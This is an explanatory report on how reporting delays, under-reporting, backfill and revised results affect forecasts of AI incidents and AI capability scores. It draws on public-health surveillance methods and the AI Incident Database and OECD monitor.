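# Data reporting quality and forecast accuracy for AI incidents and capability results

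## What data do forecasts of AI incidents and capabilities rest on?

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a chatbot encouraging a user to hurt himself. A capability result is a measured score or finding about what an AI model can do, such as the share of problems it solves on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Forecasters try to predict both from voluntary and mandatory reports, and when the forecast period ends, they check their forecasts against more reports of the same kind. The recorded outcome that settles a forecast is called its resolution.

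Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) is a typical incident question. The site, where members of the public assign probabilities to possible answers, asked how many AI incidents and hazards in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would record for February through May 2026. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Its count for the same four months was 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025. Growth at the same rate would have brought the 2026 count to about 180, but an early crowd forecast gave only a 2% chance of 165 or more and a 72.5% chance of 105 to 134. The crowd may have been right to expect slower growth, but it could not tell from the two past totals, because they don't show whether the rise came from more AI in hospitals, worse AI, or more journalists writing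 about it.

For capabilities, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the year's AI results. One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2% when the survey began and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the question resolved at 40.7%. This close match overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because the median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30% too low and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high.

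### Who supplies the reports

A voluntary database collects incidents from news or from submissions that no law requires. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. A lab disclosure is anything an AI developer publishes or tells others about its models' abilities, tests or incidents. For instance, the 24% in the FrontierMath question came from OpenAI's own test of o3.

In official surveillance, a public body collects reports required by law, with set criteria and deadlines. California does this for self-driving cars. Companies testing them there must report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). Few other areas of AI have anything comparable. For scams, fraud and blackmail, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found many documented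 cases but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

Even with perfect reporting, two sources could disagree because they define an incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires that harm occurred. The paper also notes that none of the definitions settles whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people, counts as one incident or many.

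### Completeness, timeliness and correctness

Public health agencies have long dealt with patchy reports, and their terms also apply to data on AI incidents and capabilities. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines data quality as completeness and validity (here called correctness). It treats timeliness, or how quickly a report moves from one step to the next, as a separate attribute. A source can do well on one of these and badly on another. A news-based database may log an event the next morning but get the cause wrong, while a regulator's file may be accurate but arrive a year late.

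*Data quality monitoring and surveillance system evaluation* (Brazil, Ciancio and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of incomplete data, missing records and records with blank fields. European HIV data for 2009 gave the patient's age in 99% of records but the stage of the disease in only 35%. For forecasting incident counts, a missing date is the most harmful gap, because an undated incident cannot be placed in a time series.

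Brazil and colleagues also separate cases that no doctor diagnosed from cases that a doctor diagnosed but did not report. Similarly, a hospital may never notice that its triage software ranks patients wrongly, or it may notice and not report it. Both leave the same gap in the data, but only the second is withholding, which means knowing of a reportable fact and not reporting it.

The completeness of capability results depends on whether anyone ran the test on the strongest models and published the score, and their correctness on how the test was run.

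### What goes into a recorded count

Four quantities determine how many incidents a forecaster can expect to find in a dataset on a given day:

**expected recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability × share of reports that have arrived**

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per unit of exposure is the number of harmful events per mile or per conversation. Multiplied together, these give the number of events that happened. Reporting probability is the chance that an event that happened ever enters the data. The last factor covers delay: of all the reports that will eventually come in, some are still on their way when the forecaster looks. (Estimating the full total from such unfinished data is called nowcasting.)

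The equation above builds on a standard statistical model. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes this model. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with average λ. Each event is reported with probability *p*, so the reported count is also Poisson, with average λ*p*. The equation splits λ into exposure and harm per unit of exposure, and adds the delay.

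An invented chatbot shows how far the recorded count can drift from the risk.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harmful events per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
| Events that happened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 5% |
| Share of reports that have arrived | 100% | 80% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

Recorded incidents have doubled because the press began paying attention, which made incidents more likely to be reported. Harm per conversation has halved, but use grew enough to keep total harm unchanged. Once the late reports arrive, the year 2 count will rise to 50 and the apparent deterioration will look even worse.

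Something similar may have happened with real chatbots. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many conversations Americans held with AI systems while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the bad responses from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew by a factor of 1.7, but harm per conversation fell by roughly 45%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, a few of them covering many cases.

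These are rough figures. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent to every chatbot on the market. When they simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, exposure rose while harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of draws, and no trend was clear enough to classify in 31.6%.

They needed outside material because counts alone cannot separate how often events happen from how often they are reported. A hundred events with a 10% chance of a report and twenty events with a 50% chance both give ten reports on average. Brennan and colleagues point out that a reporting probability of 100% also always fits the data. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves, for incidents that residents report to their city, that a longer record of distinct incidents makes the estimate of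 the combined rate more precise but cannot separate the rate into its parts. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) covers delay and under-reporting in a single model and has the same limitation. Without some observed true counts, the analyst must bring in outside knowledge, such as a plausible range for the overall reporting rate.

Extra variables help less than one might hope. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 observations in which one variable affected the true rate and another affected the probability of reporting. They could not even tell whether the second variable made reports more or less likely.

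Data that miss most events can still support accurate trend forecasts, though. If 2% of events are recorded every year, records grow at the same rate as events. The CDC likewise notes that a disease surveillance system that misses many cases can still track a trend if the share it catches stays reasonably constant. A change in that share would distort the trend, and the share probably does change for AI incidents, which reach the databases mostly through the news.

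### Where poor data enter a forecast

Poor data can harm a forecast if it is in the history the forecast is fitted to, the starting value it extrapolates from, or the recorded outcome it is scored against.

A model fitted to the invented chatbot's history would extrapolate a yearly doubling and predict 80 incidents for year 3, even though most of the increase came from a change in press coverage. Changes to benchmarks can similarly distort capability trends. OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, changes continuously. According to Epoch AI, a single July update altered most of its tasks, so a trend line through scores from before and after that update combines results from two different tests.

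An outdated baseline measurably hurt forecasts in the 2025 survey. Respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the organisers gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion that used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December the true baseline was about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $14.1 billion from the old baseline and $19.2 billion from the new one. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The old baseline therefore accounts for about a third of that forecaster's error, and the rest comes from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, which few people expected.

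For FrontierMath, the starting value of 24% came from OpenAI's testing, but the resolution came from Epoch AI's, which often gives somewhat lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Someone who started from 24% and forecast 40% expected a gain of 16 points, but the gain on Epoch AI's scale was 22, so they underestimated the progress even though their forecast of the final score was right.

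Resolutions can also be incomplete or change. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, resolved at 1.13 against a median forecast of 1.1, but that score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had tested them. On OSWorld, Epoch AI first gave the year's best result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Eli Lifland was in charge of resolution decisions for this survey and, as he explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

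A forecast of recorded incidents can still score well even if the count is a poor measure of danger. A forecaster who predicted 40 for the invented chatbot's second year would have matched the database exactly, but it would have been a mistake to treat the doubling as a measure of the chatbot's danger. Similarly, the Good Judgment Open question resolves on the OECD's chart once the May figures are available, so forecasters can do well on it by predicting the volume of news stories about medical AI. Judging whether patients are safer would take estimates of exposure and reporting probability, which the question doesn't require.

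### Scoring a forecast

Four of the survey's benchmark questions used percentages. The median forecasts for these missed by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), 20 on Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), 12.6 on OSWorld and 0.7 on FrontierMath. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses regardless of direction, was 10.1 points. It would have been 8.5 with the uncorrected OSWorld figure.

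The Brier score for yes-or-no questions is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The survey included questions on whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three levels, so the squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

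A fourth question, on persuasion, had a median forecast of 40% but could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework. A "no" would have lowered the average score to 0.23, and a "yes" would have raised it to 0.28. With so few questions, that one missing resolution determines whether the forecasters did better or worse than a coin toss.

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's intervals. If a forecaster gives an 80% interval for each of ten months and six of the outcomes fall inside, coverage is 60%, and the intervals were too narrow. Epoch AI reports a related figure, the share of respondents whose 80% interval contained the answer to a given question. It ranged from 57.7% for revenue to 87.0% for SWE-Bench Verified. Since everyone answering a question faces the same outcome, one surprising result can fall outside most of the intervals,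 so a low figure on a single question is weak evidence of general overconfidence. Coverage can also change when a result is corrected. An interval of 50% to 70% on OSWorld contained the original score of 66.3% but not the corrected score of 72.6%.

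## How do late and revised reports distort a forecast?

Forecasters rely most on the newest months, for which the smallest share of reports has arrived. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist on 10 March, a newspaper covers the crash on 2 April, and a volunteer adds it to a database on 20 June. The reporting delay, the time between an event and its record appearing in the data, is 102 days. The new record raises the total for March almost three months after March ended. Statisticians call such additions to past periods backfill. A copy of the database downloaded in May has a lower total for March than one downloaded in July. Each copy is a data vintage, meaning the dataset as it stood on a given date.

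*Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an event's reference date, the day it belongs to, from its report date, the day a figure for it becomes available. An analyst can count incidents by either date, and the choice can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues counted self-driving incidents by the date of the incident, one of their models showed the rate rising by 44% about every 37 months. Counting by report date gave a falling trend. The rise is uncertain, because a straight line through the same incident-date counts was almost flat. The 75 incidents drew 565 news reports, some long after the event, so a count by report date partly measures how long journalists kept covering each incident.

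### Why the newest months seem to fall

Abraham and colleagues also fitted a curve to the delays between self-driving incidents and the news reports about them. They used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Most delays are then short and a few are extremely long. The logarithm has mean μ = 2.84 and standard deviation σ = 2.59. The paper gives no unit, but days fits best with the average delay of 170 days in the same data. The share of reports that arrive within *t* days is

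**share arrived = Φ((ln *t* − μ) / σ)**

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For 30 days, (3.40 − 2.84) / 2.59 is 0.22, and 59% of the bell curve lies below that. The same calculation gives 74% within 90 days, 82% within six months and 88% within a year. Half the reports arrive within 17 days.

Now imagine that exactly 100 incidents happen every month, spread evenly over the month, and that every one of them eventually gets a report. With these delays, the series would look like this on two different dates:

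| Month of incident | Incidents that happened | Recorded by 30 June | Recorded by 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 81 | 83 |
| February | 100 | 79 | 81 |
| March | 100 | 76 | 79 |
| April | 100 | 71 | 76 |
| May | 100 | 64 | 71 |
| June | 100 | 44 | 64 |
| July | 100 | – | 44 |

On 30 June, incidents seem to have fallen by almost half since January. A month later, the June figure has risen to 64, but the July figure is 44, so the latest month still appears to show a drop. A straight line through the 30 June column would predict about 12 incidents for December, but the actual number will be 100.

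### Estimating the reports still to come

The simplest correction, or nowcast, divides the count so far by the share expected to have arrived:

**estimated final count = count so far ÷ expected share arrived**

For June in the table, dividing the current count of 44 by the expected share of 0.44 gives an estimated final count of 100. *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022) estimates the expected share from older periods whose counts have settled, dividing their total count at the same age by their total final count. This requires old vintages of the data, or at least the date each record arrived.

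Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the share of reports that have arrived works badly when counts are small. The AI Incident Database has between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, and none in 57% of months. If 44% of reports have arrived, each recorded incident counts as 2.3, so one extra news story can double the estimate. A month with no reports gets an estimate of zero, even if some are still on their way. If two incidents happened, there is a 31% chance that neither has been reported yet. Beesley and colleagues found the same instability with dengue fever in Puerto Rico, where only about 5% of cases were reported in the first week, so each counted as 20.

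Drawing many possible final counts improves on using a single estimate. In the formula that Beesley and colleagues propose, the spread of these draws depends on how much is missing. With 44 incidents recorded and 44% expected to have arrived, the draws centre on 100 with a standard deviation of about 11. With 2 recorded, they centre on 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2.4, which is more than half the estimate. For dengue, forecasts built on such draws had 95% intervals that contained the final count nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 65% for plain division. If a month has no reports, however, the formula gives zero with no spread. Another of their methods fits all the months together and treats the expected share as a known multiplier, so the estimate for an empty month can use data from neighbouring months.

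Reporting delays that change over time are a more serious problem. Beesley and colleagues simulated dengue data in which the share of cases reported immediately was 5% for years and then jumped to 50%. A correction based on the old share multiplies the first count by 20 when it should double it, so the estimate is ten times too high. The 95% intervals contained the outcome only 10% to 60% of the time. When the share instead fell from 50% to 5%, the correction was far too small but still better than no correction. They conclude that underestimating the missing share is safer than badly overestimating it.

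Their best remedy for changing delays was to estimate the share of eventual reports that had arrived from the last few weeks of data, by checking how much those weeks' counts had grown since first publication. In the simulations with a sudden change, this raised the coverage of one-week forecasts from under 20% to 95%. Leaving out the newest data also worked well, and they recommend it when fewer than half of the eventual reports have arrived. On the self-driving curve, 44% of reports have arrived for the current month and 64% for the month before, so a forecaster would drop only the current month.

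Correcting for late and revised reports sometimes makes a forecast worse. For influenza-like illness in individual US states, where reporting sometimes changed sharply from one season to the next, one of two forecasting models did better on average with uncorrected data than with any correction. AI incidents have even smaller counts, and there is less reason to expect their reporting delays to be stable.

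### How far to trust the delay figures for AI incidents

The self-driving curve describes the delays only roughly. A lognormal distribution with those parameters has an average of about 490 days, not 170. This is partly because Abraham and colleagues discarded negative delays and those longer than five years, but cutting the curve off at five years lowers its average to about 110 days, which is too low. They also corrected only the latest six months, because 95% of observed delays were shorter than that. On the fitted curve, 18% of reports are still missing after six months, and it takes more than three years for 95% to arrive. A forecaster should raise a six-month-old count by about a fifth if they trust the curve, or by about a twentieth if they trust the observed delays.

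The curve may also overstate how long it takes for a typical crash to be first reported. The method measures the delay from an incident to a news report, and most incidents had several reports. If the fit used all 565 reports, follow-up articles about old crashes lengthened the delays.

Deepfake incidents seem to surface much faster. For incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% were in the data within four months. Such short delays are plausible for a fake video that spreads in public. Before 2019, delays of several years were common because people often discovered the incidents in retrospect.

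However, some of this speed-up is an artefact. The deepfake data end in September 2025, which left eight years to discover an incident from 2017 but at most 21 months to discover one from 2024. Incidents from 2024 that are discovered after that date are missing, so recent delays look shorter than they are.

Abraham and colleagues corrected the last four months of the deepfake series, multiplying the newest month's count by at most five. They chose this cap to prevent implausible corrections and acknowledge that it would leave recent counts too low if the true delays have a longer tail. The cap could also be too high. If half of all incidents get a report within a day, the newest month's count should need to be multiplied by at most a little more than two.

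### From news report to database entry

All these figures stop at the news report. A forecaster who uses the database must also wait for an editor to find the report and create an entry. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May through July 2026, with the recorded date of each. Sorted by that date, they fall out as follows:

| Date of incident | Entries added May–July 2026 |
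|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | 12 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 |
| May 2026 | 28 |
| June 2026 | 13 |
| July 2026 | 15 |
| No date | 4 |

Of the 144 dated entries, 53 (37%) concern events from earlier years, so they entered the database at least four months after the event. One is a San Francisco collision on 16 February 2025 in which two Waymo robotaxis allegedly contributed to a cyclist's injuries. That entry was added at least 14 months later. If incidents are becoming more frequent, recent events make up a larger share of a batch like this, so 37% would understate the share of incidents that are eventually added this late.

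The bottom of the table shows the same misleading drop as the invented series. Recorded incidents halve between May and June, but more entries for June and July were bound to follow. Atherton notes that several incidents involving AI agents near the end of July missed the cutoff and would appear in the next roundup.

The figure for May is also unusually high, because 8 of its 28 entries come from Kosovo. Reports of AI-generated media around the country's election led Atherton to read the local coverage and then work back through earlier months. This produced 15 entries, including six from August to December 2025. Kosovan media had already reported the earlier incidents, but these had received little or no attention abroad and entered the database only after an editor looked for them.

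Nobody could have predicted that delay from past delays, because it depended on one person's choice of project. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company. Even without the 15 Kosovo entries, 36% of the batch is from earlier years. The batch also contains groups of self-driving incidents and older chatbot cases that came partly from the same kind of systematic search.

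Many of the dates are approximate. Eighteen of the 144 fall on the first of a month, compared with about five expected by chance, and two entries are dated 1 January 2020. The first of the month probably often stands in for an unknown day. Such errors hardly affect a delay of a year, but a median delay of one day is reliable only if the dates are exact.

### What late data cost epidemic forecasters

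Disease forecasters can measure how much late and revised reports distort a forecast, because for some diseases they have both the counts available at the time and the final ones. Beesley and colleagues ran two forecasting models on uncorrected counts of dengue in Puerto Rico and influenza-like illness across the US. The models' 95% intervals contained the final count only 2% to 60% of the time. Delay therefore distorts the central estimate and also makes forecasters overconfident, since a model that treats an incomplete count as exact does not widen its intervals to allow for revisions.

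Tang and colleagues trained a model to predict how much health data would later change, using inputs such as recent values, the day of the week and the size of recent revisions. For US insurance claims involving COVID-19, counts that were two weeks old still differed from their later values by about 20%, and the model reduced this error to 11–13%. The gains were largest for the newest data. Massachusetts case counts reported one day after the date they covered were off by a factor of about 13, while the model's estimates were off by about 13%. But the model became less accurate during the Omicron wave of late 2021 and early 2022, when the pattern of revisions changed abruptly and the model was still relying on older patterns.

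Tang and colleagues also chose to treat claim counts as final after 60 days, by which time about 90% of claims had typically arrived. In most states, the count for 1 August 2021 kept changing for more than 180 days. Waiting that long would have given the model accurate targets, but they would have come from an older period, when reporting may have worked differently.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting delays*, estimated delays in data from the first COVID-19 wave without any vintages (earlier versions of the data). In Spain, reported deaths peaked on 1 April 2020, but the reported number of infectious people peaked 22 days later. In a standard epidemic model, daily deaths and daily recoveries are both proportional to the number of infectious people, so all three should peak together. The researchers searched for the delays that would align the three series, removed them, and forecast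 from the result.

This cut forecast error by nearly half in Denmark, the best result among eight regions, but only slightly in Germany and hardly at all in Wuhan and Hubei. Ma and colleagues suggest that delays there were changing as China expanded its testing. Early in the outbreak, Hubei raised its testing capacity from 200 to 2,000 people a day. The frequently quoted "up to 50%" is a best case, and it depended on a known relationship between three series. AI incidents have no comparable relationship, such as a fixed ratio of lawsuits to chatbot harms.

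### Testing a model on numbers nobody had yet

Revisions can also make a forecasting method look better than it is. Researchers often test a new method by choosing a past date, forecasting the weeks that followed and comparing the forecasts with what happened. If they use today's version of the old data, the method receives corrections that nobody had at the time, a problem statisticians call information leakage.

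Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, examined a *Nature* paper by Aygün and colleagues on an AI system that writes scientific software. In one test, the system forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season. Its forecasts had a weighted interval score of 25.9, 11% better than the 29.1 of the CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many teams. The score penalises intervals that are wide or miss the outcome, so lower is better. But the ensemble's teams forecast in real time, while the AI system used the revised data.

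Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the last available data point later changed:

| Later revision of the last data point | AI system's score relative to the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

The AI system and the ensemble performed equally well where the data had barely changed, but the AI system was 31% better where the last data point had changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week produced a fifth of the total difference between them. In those nine, the ensemble's forecasts were far off because of provisional numbers that the AI system never received.

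This is strong evidence that leakage produced most or all of the reported advantage. It doesn't show that the method is poor, since matching the ensemble is an achievement. A revised version of the system then competed in real time in the 2025/26 season, without access to future corrections, and came first for all three diseases it forecast.

Other evidence suggests that bad data need not change which methods perform best. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared ways of combining the forecasts that teams submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Their data contained outliers and large revisions, but a supplementary analysis found that the methods' relative performance held up despite these reporting anomalies.

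The two findings are compatible. Ray and colleagues gave every method only the data available at the time, so later corrections could not favour any one of them. In the *Nature* comparison, only one side had the corrections. Ray and colleagues insist on using the data as originally reported, because a combined forecast trained on revised data can gain a substantial advantage over one that is not. A stable ranking also reveals little about the size of the errors, since bad data can make every method less accurate without changing their order.

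They also describe a backlog of COVID-19 deaths that appeared as a huge spike in Ohio's data in mid-February 2021. A week later, the data had been revised to spread the deaths over earlier dates. Some teams had meanwhile treated the spike as real, and their forecasts differed from others by orders of magnitude. An ensemble that averaged all teams' forecasts occasionally failed badly in such weeks, while one that took the median was much less affected. The 15 entries from Kosovo would create a small spike of the same kind for anyone who counts AI incidents by date of entry.

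### What carries over to AI incidents

The same delay calculations apply to any series with late reports, and so does the risk of leakage, in which a test uses information that was not available at the forecast date. If someone tests a forecasting model from the end of 2025 using an August 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, the data would include at least 41 incidents from 2025 that were not in the database at the end of that year. Capability forecasts have the same problem. If a test uses Epoch AI's corrected OSWorld score for a forecast dated before the correction, it includes information that forecasters did not have then.

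Researchers can partly reconstruct earlier versions of the AI incident database. Entries added from May through July 2026 are numbered 1471 to 1618, so removing everything above 1470 gives roughly the database of late April, though later edits to older entries would remain. The database also offers a complete download, so forecasters who save a copy every month will have exact monthly versions from then on.

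The halving of forecast error that correction achieved in Denmark is no guide to what a nowcast could achieve for AI incidents such as chatbot harms. Epidemic forecasters typically have many cases a week, counts that settle within months, and fairly regular reporting channels, and corrections still failed when those channels changed. Reports of AI incidents can arrive five years late, a month's count is never final, and delays depend partly on what editors decide to research. It seems more sensible to drop the newest months, or to show forecasts under several assumed delays, than to trust a single correction factor.

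Tang and colleagues point out that late reports usually raise a count but can raise or lower a fraction, because the numerator and denominator fill in at different speeds. California's mileage figures arrive once a year, while news-based incident reports keep arriving for years. A rate of incidents per mile can therefore look too high at first, when some miles are missing, and too low later, when the mileage is complete but some incidents are still missing.

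Legal deadlines would make delays shorter and more predictable. Abraham and colleagues suggest requiring reports within 24 hours for the most severe AI incidents and within 15 days for the mildest. A deadline would limit the time between noticing harm and reporting it, but it would not help anyone notice the harm sooner.

Forecasters also need to know which version of the data will settle their question. When Good Judgment Open's question on medical AI incidents came due, the counts for the two previous years had already had one or two years to gain late reports. If the OECD's monitor also adds old incidents late, a fresh count for 2026 would look low by comparison even if the true number of incidents had not changed. To score well, a forecaster should predict the count on the day of resolution, not the fuller count that later reports will produce.

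## Which AI incidents do public databases miss?

Public databases capture only a fraction of AI harms, and that fraction varies greatly by type of harm. Waiting allows late reports to arrive, but it doesn't add incidents that nobody noticed or wrote about. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and human editors, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies on software, both depend mainly on news.

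### How the two databases collect incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors review each one before publishing it. Most submissions are news articles, but some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 4,932 of them came from 123 named contributors. Most of these people submit articles they happen to read, though some also run keyword searches.

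Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Atherton, one of the database's editors, had submitted 149. The eight news sites that supplied the most reports all publish mainly in English.

Editors attach each article to an incident, the database's short summary of one event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five conditions for creating a new incident entry: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

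To avoid duplicates, editors search the existing records first. They add a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's notice about the same event to the existing incident. Some overlap is deliberate, so a coordinated disinformation campaign can have one entry for the whole operation and another for a single fake video if the video has its own date, victim or consequences.

The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure introduced in November 2024. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem to involve no harm or hazard, and a larger one checks the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Finally,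 software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether any describes the same event.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries. A court ruling on an old crash may therefore add a new incident to the monitor, whereas the AI Incident Database would attach the ruling to the existing incident. In spring 2026 the monitor had 14,530 incidents and hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, but duplicates account for some of that gap.

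Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for their study of chatbots and self-harm. In the monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database, with a tenth as many entries overall, had six individual cases for 2025.

### Six stages between an event and a database entry

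Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to enter a database, and the losses compound across stages. If 90% of the events that reach each stage pass it, 53% enter the database (0.9⁶). If the pass rate is 80%, 26% enter.

The pass rates below are invented, and real ones would differ between kinds of harm. Each rate is a share of the events that passed the previous stage.

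| Stage | What must happen | Robotaxi injures a cyclist | Biased software rejects a job applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 99% | 5% |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 95% | 50% |
| Recording | A record of the harm exists and survives | 99% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 90% | 10% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 80% | 50% |
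| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 98% | 80% |
| **All six** | | **66%** | **0.05%** |

The bottom row is the reporting probability. On these figures, one entry represents about 1.5 robotaxi injuries or 2,000 biased rejections, so readers could not tell which harm is more common from a database with equal numbers of each.

The robotaxi crash injured someone, and there are witnesses and sensor recordings. Nobody was driving, so the software is an obvious possible cause, and in California the company must report the collision. Local reporters will probably cover it. If the database misses the crash, it will most likely be at capture, because a volunteer still has to see the article and submit it. The editors will almost certainly accept the submission, since Atherton and McGregor ordinarily treat collisions involving automated driving as incidents.

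A job applicant rejected by screening software may see only a polite email and not know that the employer used software at all. To notice the harm, she would have to know how the software scored similar candidates, and the employer may have deleted those scores. If she does find out, she still needs a lawyer, regulator or journalist to take up the case, and the employer has reasons to keep quiet.

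Rules about what counts as an incident can also exclude biased hiring. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an incident needs an identifiable person or group who was subject to the decision. A study that finds a statistical disparity without identifying specific decisions of this kind is recorded as an "issue", a separate category for hazards. But this bias can often be detected only by comparing many applicants, so the best evidence of the harm may not lead to an incident record. If a class action later leads to one, that single entry may cover thousands of rejections.

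Mengesha and colleagues give bias cases that reach court a moderate chance of being included in public databases. Their example of a case with a low chance is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem.

### When an undercount spoils a trend

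A steady undercount leaves a trend intact, but a change in the reporting probability distorts it. Leaving delays aside, and expressing each change as a multiple of its earlier value:

**change in records = change in events × change in reporting probability**

Incidents could become less likely to be reported as failures become routine. A city's first robotaxi crash may get national coverage, but by the hundredth, even the local paper may not report it. Suppose injuries tripled from 100 to 300 a year while the disclosure rate in the table fell from 90% to 45%. Recorded incidents would rise by only 50%, from 66 to 99.

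Media attention can also make incidents more likely to be reported as use grows, as with the hypothetical chatbot whose recorded incidents doubled while total harm stayed the same.

Data from the OECD's monitor show that the mix of AI incidents and hazards in the media changes over time, but they don't show why. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes' share of the coverage grew, some rose and fell, and others declined. A theme's share could decline because journalists lost interest, because the harm became rarer, or only because other themes grew faster.

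The OECD also notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen because AI became safer per use, but it could equally have fallen because the media stopped covering routine failures or published many more articles about AI companies and products.

Other biases probably change slowly. News outlets favour sudden, dramatic harm to articulate, English-speaking victims over slow harm spread across many people, and this is unlikely to reverse within a year. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases like these cancel out when an analyst compares two periods using the same method of measurement.

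Both databases have changed their methods. Before November 2024, the OECD's monitor used older machine-learning techniques to select incidents, and the OECD has been reclassifying the earlier entries since. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules, and its editors adopted an expanded version of their guide in October 2026. The bias towards English-language news can also shift when one editor changes focus, as it did when Atherton searched Balkan news sources in early 2026.

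A change in the mix of incidents can distort the total number of records even if every reporting probability stays constant. At the table's rates, 100 robotaxi injuries and 100,000 biased rejections would produce 66 + 50 = 116 records. If only the rejections doubled, harmful events would almost double, but records would rise by 43%, to 166.

Trend forecasts are therefore most reliable for one kind of incident, in one database, over a period when collection methods and press interest changed little.

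### One incident or many?

The incidents that databases include can also be hard to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents to find which kinds cause editors the most trouble.

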